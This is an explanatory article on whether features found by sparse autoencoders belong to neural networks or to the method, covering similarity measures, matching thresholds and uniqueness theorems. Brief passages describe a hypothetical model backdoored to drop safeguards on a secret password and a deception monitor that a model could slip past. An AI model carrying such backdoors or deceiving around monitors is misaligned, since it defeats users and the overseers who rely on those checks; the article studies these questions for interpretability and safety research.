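# Are the features found inside neural networks properties of the model or artifacts of the discovery method?

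## What a discovered feature is, and what is in dispute

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains the behavior of neural networks by their internal computations. Much of this work breaks a network's internal activity into parts that people can understand, called features. One feature might stand for the Golden Gate Bridge, another for text in French or for errors in computer code. Researchers mostly find features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activity of the model they want to understand. They disagree about whether the features were in the model all along or were created by the SAE and the choices made in training it.

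### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which the layers share one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Each layer also contains a block of hidden units, called neurons, each of which computes a single number.

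Most attempts to read activations start from the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the further an activation reaches along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. An activation h is then roughly a weighted sum:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is the fixed direction of one feature, and each α is the strength of that feature on the current input. The best-known illustration, repeated in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), uses word vectors. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers every concept, from a weak one, which covers only some. It finds support for the weak version and well-documented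 exceptions to the strong one, such as concepts that spread over several interacting subspaces.

The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula suggests. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, seems too broad because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second, any property that people understand, would exclude a chemical structure that the protein-prediction system AlphaFold relied on before any chemist knew of it. They settled loosely on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular. Because this definition requires reliability, something that turns up in one large network but not in the next hardly counts as a feature.

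Even if features are directions, researchers still have to find which ones. No axis in the residual stream is special, because multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix and the weights that read them by its inverse changes the numbers along every axis but leaves the model's behavior the same. Neurons are different because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which makes features more likely to align with them. Early researchers hoped to interpret a network one neuron at a time, but they often found polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) repeats the standard example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

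The usual explanation was superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When most features were present on most inputs, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighboring directions were therefore 72 degrees apart, so a reading of one feature also picked up about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) of a neighbor's value. This interference causes little error if neighboring features seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step can filter out small amounts of it.

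Several researchers have returned to neurons as the unit of analysis. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that what a neuron adds to the model's output combines two unrelated concepts in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) disagrees with the case for neurons in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Measurements of 23 open models there show that larger models need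 a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

However that argument ends, neurons are part of the model regardless of how anyone interprets it, so only the description of what a neuron does can be wrong. When an SAE finds a direction, both the direction and its description are open to doubt.

### The sparse autoencoder

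An SAE takes the weighted sum above for granted and solves for the directions and the strengths together. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list f, in which nearly every number is zero:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

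One unit of the long list is a latent. The vectors d₁ to dₙ, which form the columns of the decoder matrix D, are the dictionary, and n is its width. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, grows in proportion to how active each latent is, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. The penalty includes the lengths ‖d‖ because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking every f and stretching every d, without changing the reconstruction.

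This is the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from Anthropic. Later versions differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty, as above, has the side effect of also weakening latents that ought to be strongly active.
- TopK keeps the k largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero, with k commonly between 32 and 150.
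- BatchTopK applies the same budget to a whole batch of activations, so that a complicated input can have more active latents than a simple one.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds the threshold.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to reconstruct the activation alone, which pushes general concepts into the small ones.

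The common measure of accuracy is explained variance:

1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and always guessing the average scores zero. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Up to about a third of the variation in the activations therefore lay outside the SAE's account of them.

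Many different dictionaries can achieve the same high explained variance. Replacing D with DM and f with M⁻¹f, for any invertible matrix M, can change the directions but leaves the reconstructed activation exactly the same. Training chooses among these dictionaries by favoring sparse latents and requiring them to be non-negative. If the model builds each activation from a few features, sparsity is a good guide to the model's own directions, and theorems guarantee a unique answer under certain conditions. Training still produces a dictionary when the model doesn't work this way, and that dictionary may be very readable. The loss also doesn't measure how the model uses the activation afterward.

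It therefore helps to distinguish latents, which are units of a trained SAE, from features, which are things the model represents. Templeton and colleagues, like many others, use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that latents correspond to things the model represents, the point in dispute. In their largest dictionary, 65% of the 34 million latents were dead, meaning that they never became active over a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million live ones. Live latents can also fit their concepts badly. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that does not activate on "short" because another latent, specific to that word, has absorbed part of the first latent's direction.

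Good scores on standard evaluations do not show that an SAE's latents are features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several of these evaluations.

### Four claims that often run together

Someone who calls a latent a real feature of the model may mean at least four things:

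- It is reproducible if it returns when someone trains the SAE again on the same model with the same settings.
- It is robust if it survives a change in those settings, such as the width of the dictionary, the type of sparsity or the text that supplies the activations.
- It is universal if separately trained models contain a counterpart.
- It is used if the model's later computation depends on it.

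A latent can be reproducible without being robust. In the forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…*, StefanHex imagines a language model trained on text without Wikipedia, and an SAE trained on that model's activations over text that includes it. The SAE will probably have a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax. The latent may well reappear in every new SAE training run on that text, because the pattern is common there, but it should vanish if the SAE is trained on text without Wikipedia. StefanHex would not call it a feature of the model, because the model never encountered the concept in training.

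A feature can be robust without being universal. Suppose a developer trains one model to drop its safeguards when a prompt contains a secret password. SAEs of many widths and types trained on that model might all contain a latent for the password, while SAEs trained on other companies' models would not. The feature would still belong to the first model. Universality is therefore too strict a test of whether a feature belongs to a model, though it may be good evidence when it holds.

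Another of StefanHex's hypothetical cases shows how a latent could be universal but unused. An SAE trained on a model that plays the board games Civilization and Risk finds a latent that looks like "strategic deception". The model computes with a broader feature for power dynamics, and the deceptive moves in those two games happen to cluster in one direction. A second model with the same habits could show the same cluster, and an SAE would find the same latent there, even though neither model uses it. Anyone who monitored that latent would miss deception that arises from power dynamics in other settings.

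Finally, a direction can be used without being reproducible. Researchers have found a single direction in the residual stream that steers a model toward or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues caution that this direction may not be the only representation of refusal, or a complete one, because other structures may also affect refusal. If so, another training run could return a different direction that steers refusal about as well.

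The claim that the model uses a feature is also the hardest to establish, because adding a large vector to an activation can change the output even if the model never produces such a vector on its own. Barez and colleagues propose checking whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone is enough to produce the behavior, and whether its effects match its description. Shi and colleagues likewise rank claims about a feature on a scale that places a successful probe (a simple classifier that reads a named property off the activations) near the bottom. The upper levels require intervening on the feature and measuring the change in behavior.

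### The three positions, and why safety researchers care

On one view, training builds a definite set of features into a model, and dictionaries disagree because the tools are imperfect or the data too limited. The opposing view is that activations allow many decompositions of about equal quality, and that the researcher's choice of objective, width and data determines which one results. Barez and colleagues come close to this view when they advise presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features. A third position is that the subspaces spanned by groups of directions are real and recur, while the single directions within them are partly arbitrary, much as a floor is a definite plane but can be described with different pairs of axes. The dispute is pressing because two SAEs that differ only in their random seed may share only 30% of their features.

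Much in AI safety once depended on the answer. An early hope was to list every feature in a model and then search the list. If nothing on it could give rise to deliberate deception, researchers would have more reason for confidence than behavioral tests can provide, since those cover only the inputs someone thought to try. This plan assumes that there is only one such list. If a second training run yields a different list, researchers can conclude little about the model from the absence of a deception latent in the first. They can conclude little from its presence either, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, as Templeton and colleagues warned when they reported latents for deception and power-seeking. They also acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete.

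Two laboratories that pursued full decomposition have since changed course. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving concrete problems directly. At Anthropic, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift toward research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical, such as newer models doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, and they do not settle whether features are real. More modest plans still depend on some of the four claims, but rarely on all of them. For example, a monitor that checks a single latent for signs of deception does not require universality, but it fails if the model can deceive without activating that latent.

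## How to measure whether two sets of features agree

A figure such as 30% overlap depends on a rule for deciding when two latents are the same, and different rules can give very different figures for the same two dictionaries. Neuroscientists devised some of these rules to compare brains, whose neurons do not correspond. Other rules require the directions to lie in one space, so they work only for dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same model. For the dispute about features, it matters most which differences a rule ignores, because a high score is no evidence that those differences are absent.

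### Comparing responses to the same inputs

Suppose two systems (brains, networks or SAEs) receive the same M inputs. Table X holds the first system's responses, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. A unit can be a neuron, a latent or a voxel (a small block of tissue in a brain scan). Table Y holds the second system's responses, with the inputs in the same order. The first system has N₁ units and the second has N₂, which may differ. The formulas below assume every column averages zero, which researchers ensure by subtracting each column's mean.

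Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids matching units altogether. For each system, the researcher takes every pair of inputs i and j and computes Dᵢⱼ, the distance between the system's responses to them. The score is the correlation between the two lists of distances:

RSA(X, Y) = corr(Dᵢⱼ of X, Dᵢⱼ of Y), over all pairs i < j

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gives a high score if each system responds similarly to two dogs and differently to a dog and a truck, whichever neurons carry the difference. It ignores rotations of the response space and changes of overall scale. If the researcher correlates the ranks of the distances, it also ignores any stretching that keeps them in the same order. The score does depend on how many units share an axis. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that two networks can have exactly the same axes and still produce very different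 distances, because one devotes more units to some of them.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common choice for comparing artificial networks, uses inner products instead of distances. Its linear form is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit of one system and every unit of the other. The denominator ensures that a system scores 1 against itself. Like RSA, CKA ignores rotation and overall scale.

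Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation that brings one set of responses closest to the other. After scaling both tables to the same overall size, the researcher computes

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖, over all rotations and reflections Q

A distance of zero means that the two sets of responses have the same shape. Neuroscientists extend Procrustes alignment to many brains with hyperalignment. They rotate each person's responses toward a shared template, average the rotated responses to get a better template, and repeat. This produces a common space for comparing people. Comparisons in that space ignore the same differences as a single Procrustes alignment.

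Linear regression is more permissive still. It predicts each unit of Y from a weighted sum of all the units of X:

Ŷ = XW, with W chosen to make ‖Y − XW‖² small

When regression is used to predict one set of features, Y, from another, X, the score is usually the correlation between predicted and actual responses on inputs held back from the fitting. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that regression ignores any invertible linear transformation, including stretching and skewing as well as rotation. It is also one-sided, since X may predict Y well even when Y predicts X badly. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that the many free parameters in such a fit can hide important differences between systems.

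### Matching single units

None of these measures asks whether a particular unit in one system has a counterpart in the other. To ask that, scale every column to length 1, so that the product xᵢ · yⱼ is the correlation between unit i of the first system and unit j of the second. The simplest score then gives each unit its best partner:

semi(X, Y) = (1/N₁) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

This measure, semi-matching, ignores the order of the units and any units of Y that no unit of X is matched to. A large system therefore tends to look similar to everything. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) give an example with three networks. The first two have three units each and are uncorrelated with each other. The third has six units, including a perfect match for every unit in the other two. Semi-matching scores each small network at 1 against the large one, even though the small networks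 score 0 against each other.

Their alternative, soft matching, makes every unit on both sides count equally:

soft(X, Y) = max Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

The entries of P are nonnegative weights. Each row of P must sum to 1/N₁ and each column to 1/N₂, so a unit's share can be split among several partners, but no unit can be left out. In the example, soft matching scores each small network at 0.5 against the large one. When the systems have equal numbers of units, the best plan gives each unit's whole share to one partner, and the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

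Soft matching, the stricter measure, can change a scientific conclusion. Khosla and Williams compared four image-recognition networks with brain scans of people looking at the same pictures. Under linear regression, all the networks fitted three parts of the visual system in much the same order. Under soft matching, all four fitted the ventral stream, which supports object recognition, better than the other two regions, as one would expect of networks trained to recognize objects.

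### Why rotation hides the question

If Y = XQ for some rotation Q, the Procrustes distance is 0 and CKA is 1. These scores are the same whether Q turns the space slightly, so that each unit keeps nearly the same role, or mixes the units so thoroughly that no unit of Y resembles any unit of X. A perfect score is therefore equally consistent with the view that a model has definite features and the view that only the subspaces are real, and no measure that ignores rotation can distinguish them.

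The designers of these measures had a good reason not to require individual neurons to correspond. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that researchers who compare populations of neurons often care about the distances and angles between responses, not about single neurons. For that purpose, requiring neurons to correspond would exaggerate the difference between two brains that hold the same information.

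Khosla and Williams tested whether the axes of a network's responses are arbitrary. They took two image networks trained from different random starting weights and gradually rotated the responses of one of them. The soft-matching score was highest before any rotation and fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation should have made no difference to the score. The same happened with networks of different designs and with networks trained on different sets of images. The axes of these networks therefore agree more than they would by chance, though far from perfectly.

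That result concerns neurons, but the residual stream of a language model has no built-in axes, so the directions in a dictionary need their own test. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) offers a related approach for brain data. It breaks the responses into sparse components, then compares how often two images share the same dominant component. Rotating the responses changes the components, so this comparison is sensitive to rotation.

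### Comparing directions in a dictionary

Two SAEs trained on the same layer place their decoder vectors in the same space, so researchers can compare the vectors without running any data through the SAEs. The basic quantity is the cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which ignores length. Three scores build on it, here for two dictionaries of n latents with directions dᵢ and d′ⱼ:

- Nearest-neighbor cosine: (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)
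- One-to-one matching: max over pairings π of (1/n) Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d′π(i))
- Pairwise mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC): max over pairings π of (1/n) Σᵢ |cos(dᵢ, d′π(i))|

All three measures ignore the order of the latents. Nearest-neighbor cosine also ignores duplication, because many latents in one dictionary can share a single neighbor in the other. One-to-one matching prevents this by using each latent at most once, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possibility. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, consider one-to-one matching more principled but found little difference in practice, because it paired most latents with their nearest neighbors.

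*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) proposes PW-MCC as a standard measure. PW-MCC also ignores sign. This is questionable for most SAEs, whose latents cannot be negative, because a latent that adds a direction cannot replace one that subtracts it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) keeps the sign for SAEs and drops it only for principal components, whose signs are arbitrary.

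Song and colleagues tested PW-MCC on artificial data, where they knew the true features. When the SAE had as many latents as there were features, agreement between runs rose and fell with how well the SAE recovered the true features. When they gave the SAE 160 latents for 80 features, the match to the true features was 0.95, but the match between runs was only 0.77. Part of the reason is that the comparison with the true features averages over only the best 80 latents, while the comparison between runs averages over all 160, including the spare ones. PW-MCC can therefore be low because the SAE was too wide, even if it found the features.

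### The 0.7 threshold

Counting shared features requires a similarity cutoff, usually 0.7. Paulo and Belrose matched two SAEs of about 32,000 latents and found two peaks in the similarities, one for close counterparts and one for latents paired with something more or less unrelated. They count a latent as shared only if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

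Later work keeps the number but often changes the matching rule, so percentages from different papers are comparable only if their rules are. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares only decoder vectors and estimates a reappearance probability, the share of other training runs that contain a match. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a latent stable if it has a match in every other run and unstable if it has a match in none, and leaves the rest unlabeled. Both allow several latents to share a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports an average cosine, a count above 0.7 and a stricter count, all ignoring sign.

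A small example shows how much the rule can matter. Dictionary A consists of the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Dictionary B is A rotated by 60 degrees, which gives (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.87, 0.5). The four cosines are:

| | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.50 | −0.87 |
| A₂ | 0.87 | 0.50 |

Signed one-to-one matching can pair A₁ with B₁ and A₂ with B₂, for an average cosine of 0.5, or A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁, for an average of 0. The first pairing is better, but both of its pairs fall below the 0.7 threshold, so neither latent has a match. With nearest-neighbor cosine, B₁ is the nearest neighbor of both A₁ and A₂, at 0.5 and 0.87, so only A₂ has a match. Ignoring the sign makes the second one-to-one pairing better, with an average of 0.87 and both latents matched. Both dictionaries span the whole plane, so comparing their subspaces shows no difference.

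A and B therefore share none, half or all of their features, depending on the rule. The absolute-value rule would have given the same result for any rotation, because however far one rotates a pair of perpendicular directions in a plane, the best pairing with the originals has an absolute cosine of at least 0.71. Such high values are much less likely to arise by chance in spaces with thousands of dimensions, but the example shows why a threshold means little unless one knows how much agreement chance would produce.

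### Same direction, different behavior

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is not especially close. It also compares only the directions two latents add, not when they are active. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether matched latents have the same effect. Li trained several SAEs on layers of two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. To test a pair, Li removed one latent's contribution from a layer, separately removed that of its match in another SAE, and compared the two changes in the encoder's final output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change.

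Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the encoder, layer and width. A decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71 best predicted a pass. These thresholds were fitted beforehand on a separate setting, and the decoder threshold is far stricter than the usual one.

Li's formula for the mismatch at the layer itself explains why:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ measures how closely the two latents match in when and how strongly they are active, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Li predicts a pass when the error is at most 0.25. A pair with a c of 0.7 barely counts as a match by the usual threshold. Its error is at least 0.51 even when the two latents are active on exactly the same image patches, so it fails Li's layer-level criterion.

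Decoder cosine may still be good enough for choosing between training methods. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched latents in two ways, by their decoder vectors and by how strongly they respond to each of 50,000 images, and both gave the same ranking of training methods. Replacing a particular latent with its counterpart from another run requires a test like Li's.

### How superposition lowers the scores

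Two networks that hold the same features can also score badly if they pack those features into neurons differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculate the effect for one-to-one matching. Suppose that two networks hold the same features, but one gives each feature its own neuron and the other mixes q features equally in every neuron. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best correlation between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other is 1/√q, which is 0.71 for two features, 0.58 for three and 0.32 for ten.

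The same happens if both networks mix features but group them differently. For example, one network's neurons might combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other's combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. Each neuron then shares only one of its two features with its best partner, and their correlation is 0.5.

RSA and CKA do not match neurons, so they might seem to escape the problem. They do not, because squeezing many features into fewer neurons is not a rotation. Write a network's response as Az, where z lists the strengths of F features and A is a table of weights with N rows, one for each neuron. The inner product of the responses to inputs i and j is then

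(Azᵢ) · (Azⱼ) = zᵢᵀ G zⱼ, with G = AᵀA

G is the Gram matrix, which records how much each pair of features overlaps in the network's neurons. If the features are uncorrelated, vary equally and average zero, then over many inputs linear CKA approaches

Σ (G₁ × G₂) / (‖G₁‖ ‖G₂‖)

where the sum multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. RSA approaches the same value if it uses inner products in place of distances. The features themselves have dropped out of the formula. What remains is a comparison of how the two networks arrange them.

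If two networks represent the same 1,000 features (F) with 250 neurons (N) each, and each projects the features onto its own random 250-dimensional subspace, their expected score is about N/F, or 0.25. With independent random weights, it is N/(N + F + 1), or 0.20. Both networks may still preserve all the information about the features. If only eight features are present at a time, then according to compressed sensing theory, a small multiple of 39 neurons (8 × ln(1000/8) ≈ 39) can be enough to recover all eight.

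Suppose two other networks have 1,000 features each, share only 500 of them, and give every feature its own neuron. Their CKA score is 500/1,000, or 0.5, which is twice the score of the first pair, even though the first pair shares all its features.

One remedy is to undo the superposition first by comparing SAE latents instead of neurons. Longon and colleagues tried this on small networks that compressed 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Two networks trained from different random weights arranged their shared features differently, and nearly every neuron's best match scored below 0.5. Using SAE latents raised the soft-matching score sharply for networks with 16 or 32 neurons. With 32 neurons, where both networks represented nearly all the features, the score came close to 1. The score fell with 8 neurons, possibly because the two networks had kept different features.

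Results were less consistent in full-size image networks. For a vision transformer, SAE latents matched better than neurons at both depths tested. For the convolutional network ResNet50, they matched better in a deep layer but worse in a middle one. Linear regression generally improved when SAE latents from one network predicted the other's neurons, but got worse in most cases when they predicted the other's SAE latents. Longon and colleagues suspect this happens because the errors of two imperfect SAEs add up.

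Another experiment used the networks to predict brain scans of people viewing natural images. For the first person scanned, SAE latents gave better predictions than neurons did, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer. Three other people showed similar patterns. SAE latents are more numerous and more sparsely active than neurons, which might by itself raise a score, so the experiments included randomly initialized SAEs of the same design as a control.

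The brain result is the most interesting of these for the wider question because the SAEs had no access to brain data. But it doesn't show that the latents were already in the network, and Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs might be building new representations instead of recovering hidden ones. Comparing SAE latents removes one distortion, but it makes the measurement depend on SAEs when the dispute is about whether they find features or create them.

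### What a score has to beat

The most basic control is to compare the matching score with the score for two random dictionaries of the same size. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, reports both. The score expected by chance depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the nearest neighbor of any given direction has a cosine of only about 0.15, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be luck. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial tests, which has eight dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.35, even before searching for the best pairing.

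Random directions can still be too weak a control, because real dictionaries may share a bias that raises their similarity. Activations often lie to one side of the origin, so vectors near their average all point roughly the same way. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) measured this for cluster centers of activations, which some SAEs use as starting directions. The average cosine between different centers was 0.36 in a language model and 0.30 in an image model. It fell to about zero once they subtracted the mean activation.

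Brzozowski and Chung also found a case in which agreement came from the starting point. Archetypal SAEs, which build their directions from averages of real data, had appeared unusually stable across runs. But the runs began with identical dictionaries, so the distance between them was zero before training. When Brzozowski and Chung used different random dictionaries to start each run, the trained dictionaries ended up further apart than those of ordinary TopK SAEs. Comparing dictionaries throughout training, not just at the end, exposes this problem.

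A harder control is an SAE that trains normally except that its decoder directions stay random. Such SAEs can do nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard evaluations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a gap of 3–8% when a probe uses several latents to detect a concept. Li's output test was more discriminating, as no pair passed when the second SAE had random directions. But those SAEs reconstructed the activations less well and had more latents active, which might have made passing harder. Li therefore also shuffled the matches among ordinary trained latents, and again no pair passed.

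For measures that compare responses, the corresponding control is to shuffle the inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pair each response in one system with the response to a random input in the other, and recompute the score many times. They take a high value of these shuffled scores, τ, which chance exceeds only 5% of the time, and rescale the real score s:

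calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

The correction can be large, because the chance level of CKA rises with the number of units relative to the number of inputs. A raw score of 0.6 with a τ of 0.5 becomes 0.2. For unrelated random responses, the chance level is about N/(M + N), where N is the number of units in each system and M is the number of inputs, so two systems with 1,024 units each would score about 0.5 on 1,024 inputs. Searching many pairs of layers for the best score raises the chance level further, so the shuffled comparison has to include the same search.

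This problem affects measures of local neighborhoods much less. Mutual nearest neighbors, for example, finds the k inputs that each system treats as most similar to a given input, then averages the share that the two systems have in common across inputs. Its chance level is k/(M − 1) for M inputs, regardless of the number of units. With ten neighbors and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01. The choice between the two kinds of measure matters a good deal in the debate over whether separate models converge.

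Researchers also need to know the highest score they can expect. Brain scans are noisy, so even a perfect model could not predict them perfectly. Neuroscientists show people the same image several times, estimate from the repeats how much of the response is predictable, and divide a model's score by this noise ceiling. Longon and colleagues used three viewings of each image. Retraining an SAE on the same model with a new seed gives a roughly similar ceiling for dictionaries. If two such SAEs share 30% of their latents, an overlap of 25% between SAEs trained on different models is close to the ceiling.

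## The view that features belong to the model

The idea that features belong to networks is older than SAEs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. They also proposed that similar features form across different models and tasks, which they called universality. One of their main examples was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved edges at a particular angle. They found curve detectors in every non-trivial image model they had examined carefully, and in one model they could work out from the weights how it detected curves. But they called their claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, one of which was badly wrong.

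In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a small one-layer language model. They took no side on whether models are really composed of features or features are only a convenient description after the fact, but they thought their results on universality suggested that features have some existence beyond individual models.

Similar features in two models are indirect evidence for this view, because the similarity could come from using the same method on both. A more direct, mathematical argument is that under certain conditions a set of activations has only one sparse dictionary, so every method that succeeds in finding a sparse dictionary must find that one.

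### Why sparsity can single out one dictionary

Many dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well, but sparsity rules out most of them. A simple example is the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which stored five features in two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon.

If only one of the five features is ever present at a time, every activation lies on one of five rays from the origin. To fit the data, a dictionary of five directions that can use only one per activation must have a direction along each ray, so a slightly rotated pentagon would not work. Only one such dictionary fits, even though it has more directions than the space has dimensions.

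If two features can be present at once, the activations fill the plane, and a pentagon rotated by any angle reconstructs them perfectly, because every point is a positive combination of the two neighboring directions it lies between. Sparsity therefore determines the dictionary only if the number of features present at once is small compared with the number of dimensions.

The spark condition makes this precise. Let A be a dictionary of m directions in n dimensions, and call a list of strengths k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. The condition is:

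if Aa = Aa′ and both a and a′ are k-sparse, then a = a′

This condition means that two different k-sparse lists never produce the same activation. The difference between two such lists has at most 2k nonzero entries, so the condition holds exactly when any 2k of the directions are linearly independent. The pentagon satisfies it for k = 1 but not for k = 2, since four directions in a plane cannot be linearly independent.

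Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that this condition is enough if the data are varied enough. Take a dictionary A that satisfies it and a suitable collection of k-sparse lists a₁, a₂, and so on. Suppose another dictionary B, with the same number of directions, reproduces every data point from k-sparse lists of its own:

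Aaᵢ = Bbᵢ for every i

Then A = BPD, where P only changes the order of the directions and D only rescales them. The theorem holds however B was found, so any algorithm that reconstructs the data with at most k directions per point recovers the original dictionary, up to order and scale.

The case k = 2 shows why. Data points that mix features 1 and 2 lie in a plane. If there are enough of them, several must use the same pair of directions in B, so that pair spans the same plane. The plane alone doesn't determine the two directions within it. But points that mix features 1 and 3 lie in a second plane, which meets the first only along the direction of feature 1. B has no extra directions, so its pairs for the two planes must share one, and the shared direction must lie along that line. For larger k, the same argument works with k-dimensional subspaces. Under these assumptions, overlapping subspaces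 determine the individual directions, so the directions can't be arbitrary if the subspaces are real.

Early work on images suggested that some dictionaries are special in this way. Many algorithms learn much the same small striped patterns, known as Gabor wavelets, from different collections of natural photographs. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which researchers scrambled and compressed the image patches with a random matrix before training. The learned directions looked like noise, but correlating the learned strengths with the original patches recovered the Gabor patterns, so a dictionary can be correct even when its directions are unreadable.

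### Noise, missing combinations and spare directions

The theorem requires a great deal of data. With random strengths, k + 1 samples of every combination of k features are enough. For 16 features that occur three at a time, as in one of Song and colleagues' artificial tests, there are 560 combinations, so 2,240 samples are enough. For 32,768 features that occur 32 at a time, there are about 10¹⁰⁹ combinations. Fewer samples may be enough, and Hillar and Sommer report that computer experiments succeed with less data than their bounds require.

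*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) showed that not every combination of features has to occur. For example, if nine features are arranged in a three-by-three grid, the six combinations formed by its rows and columns are enough to isolate all nine, provided each combination occurs often enough with varied strengths. This works because each feature is the only one in both its row and its column. In general, the combinations that contain a feature must have no other feature in common.

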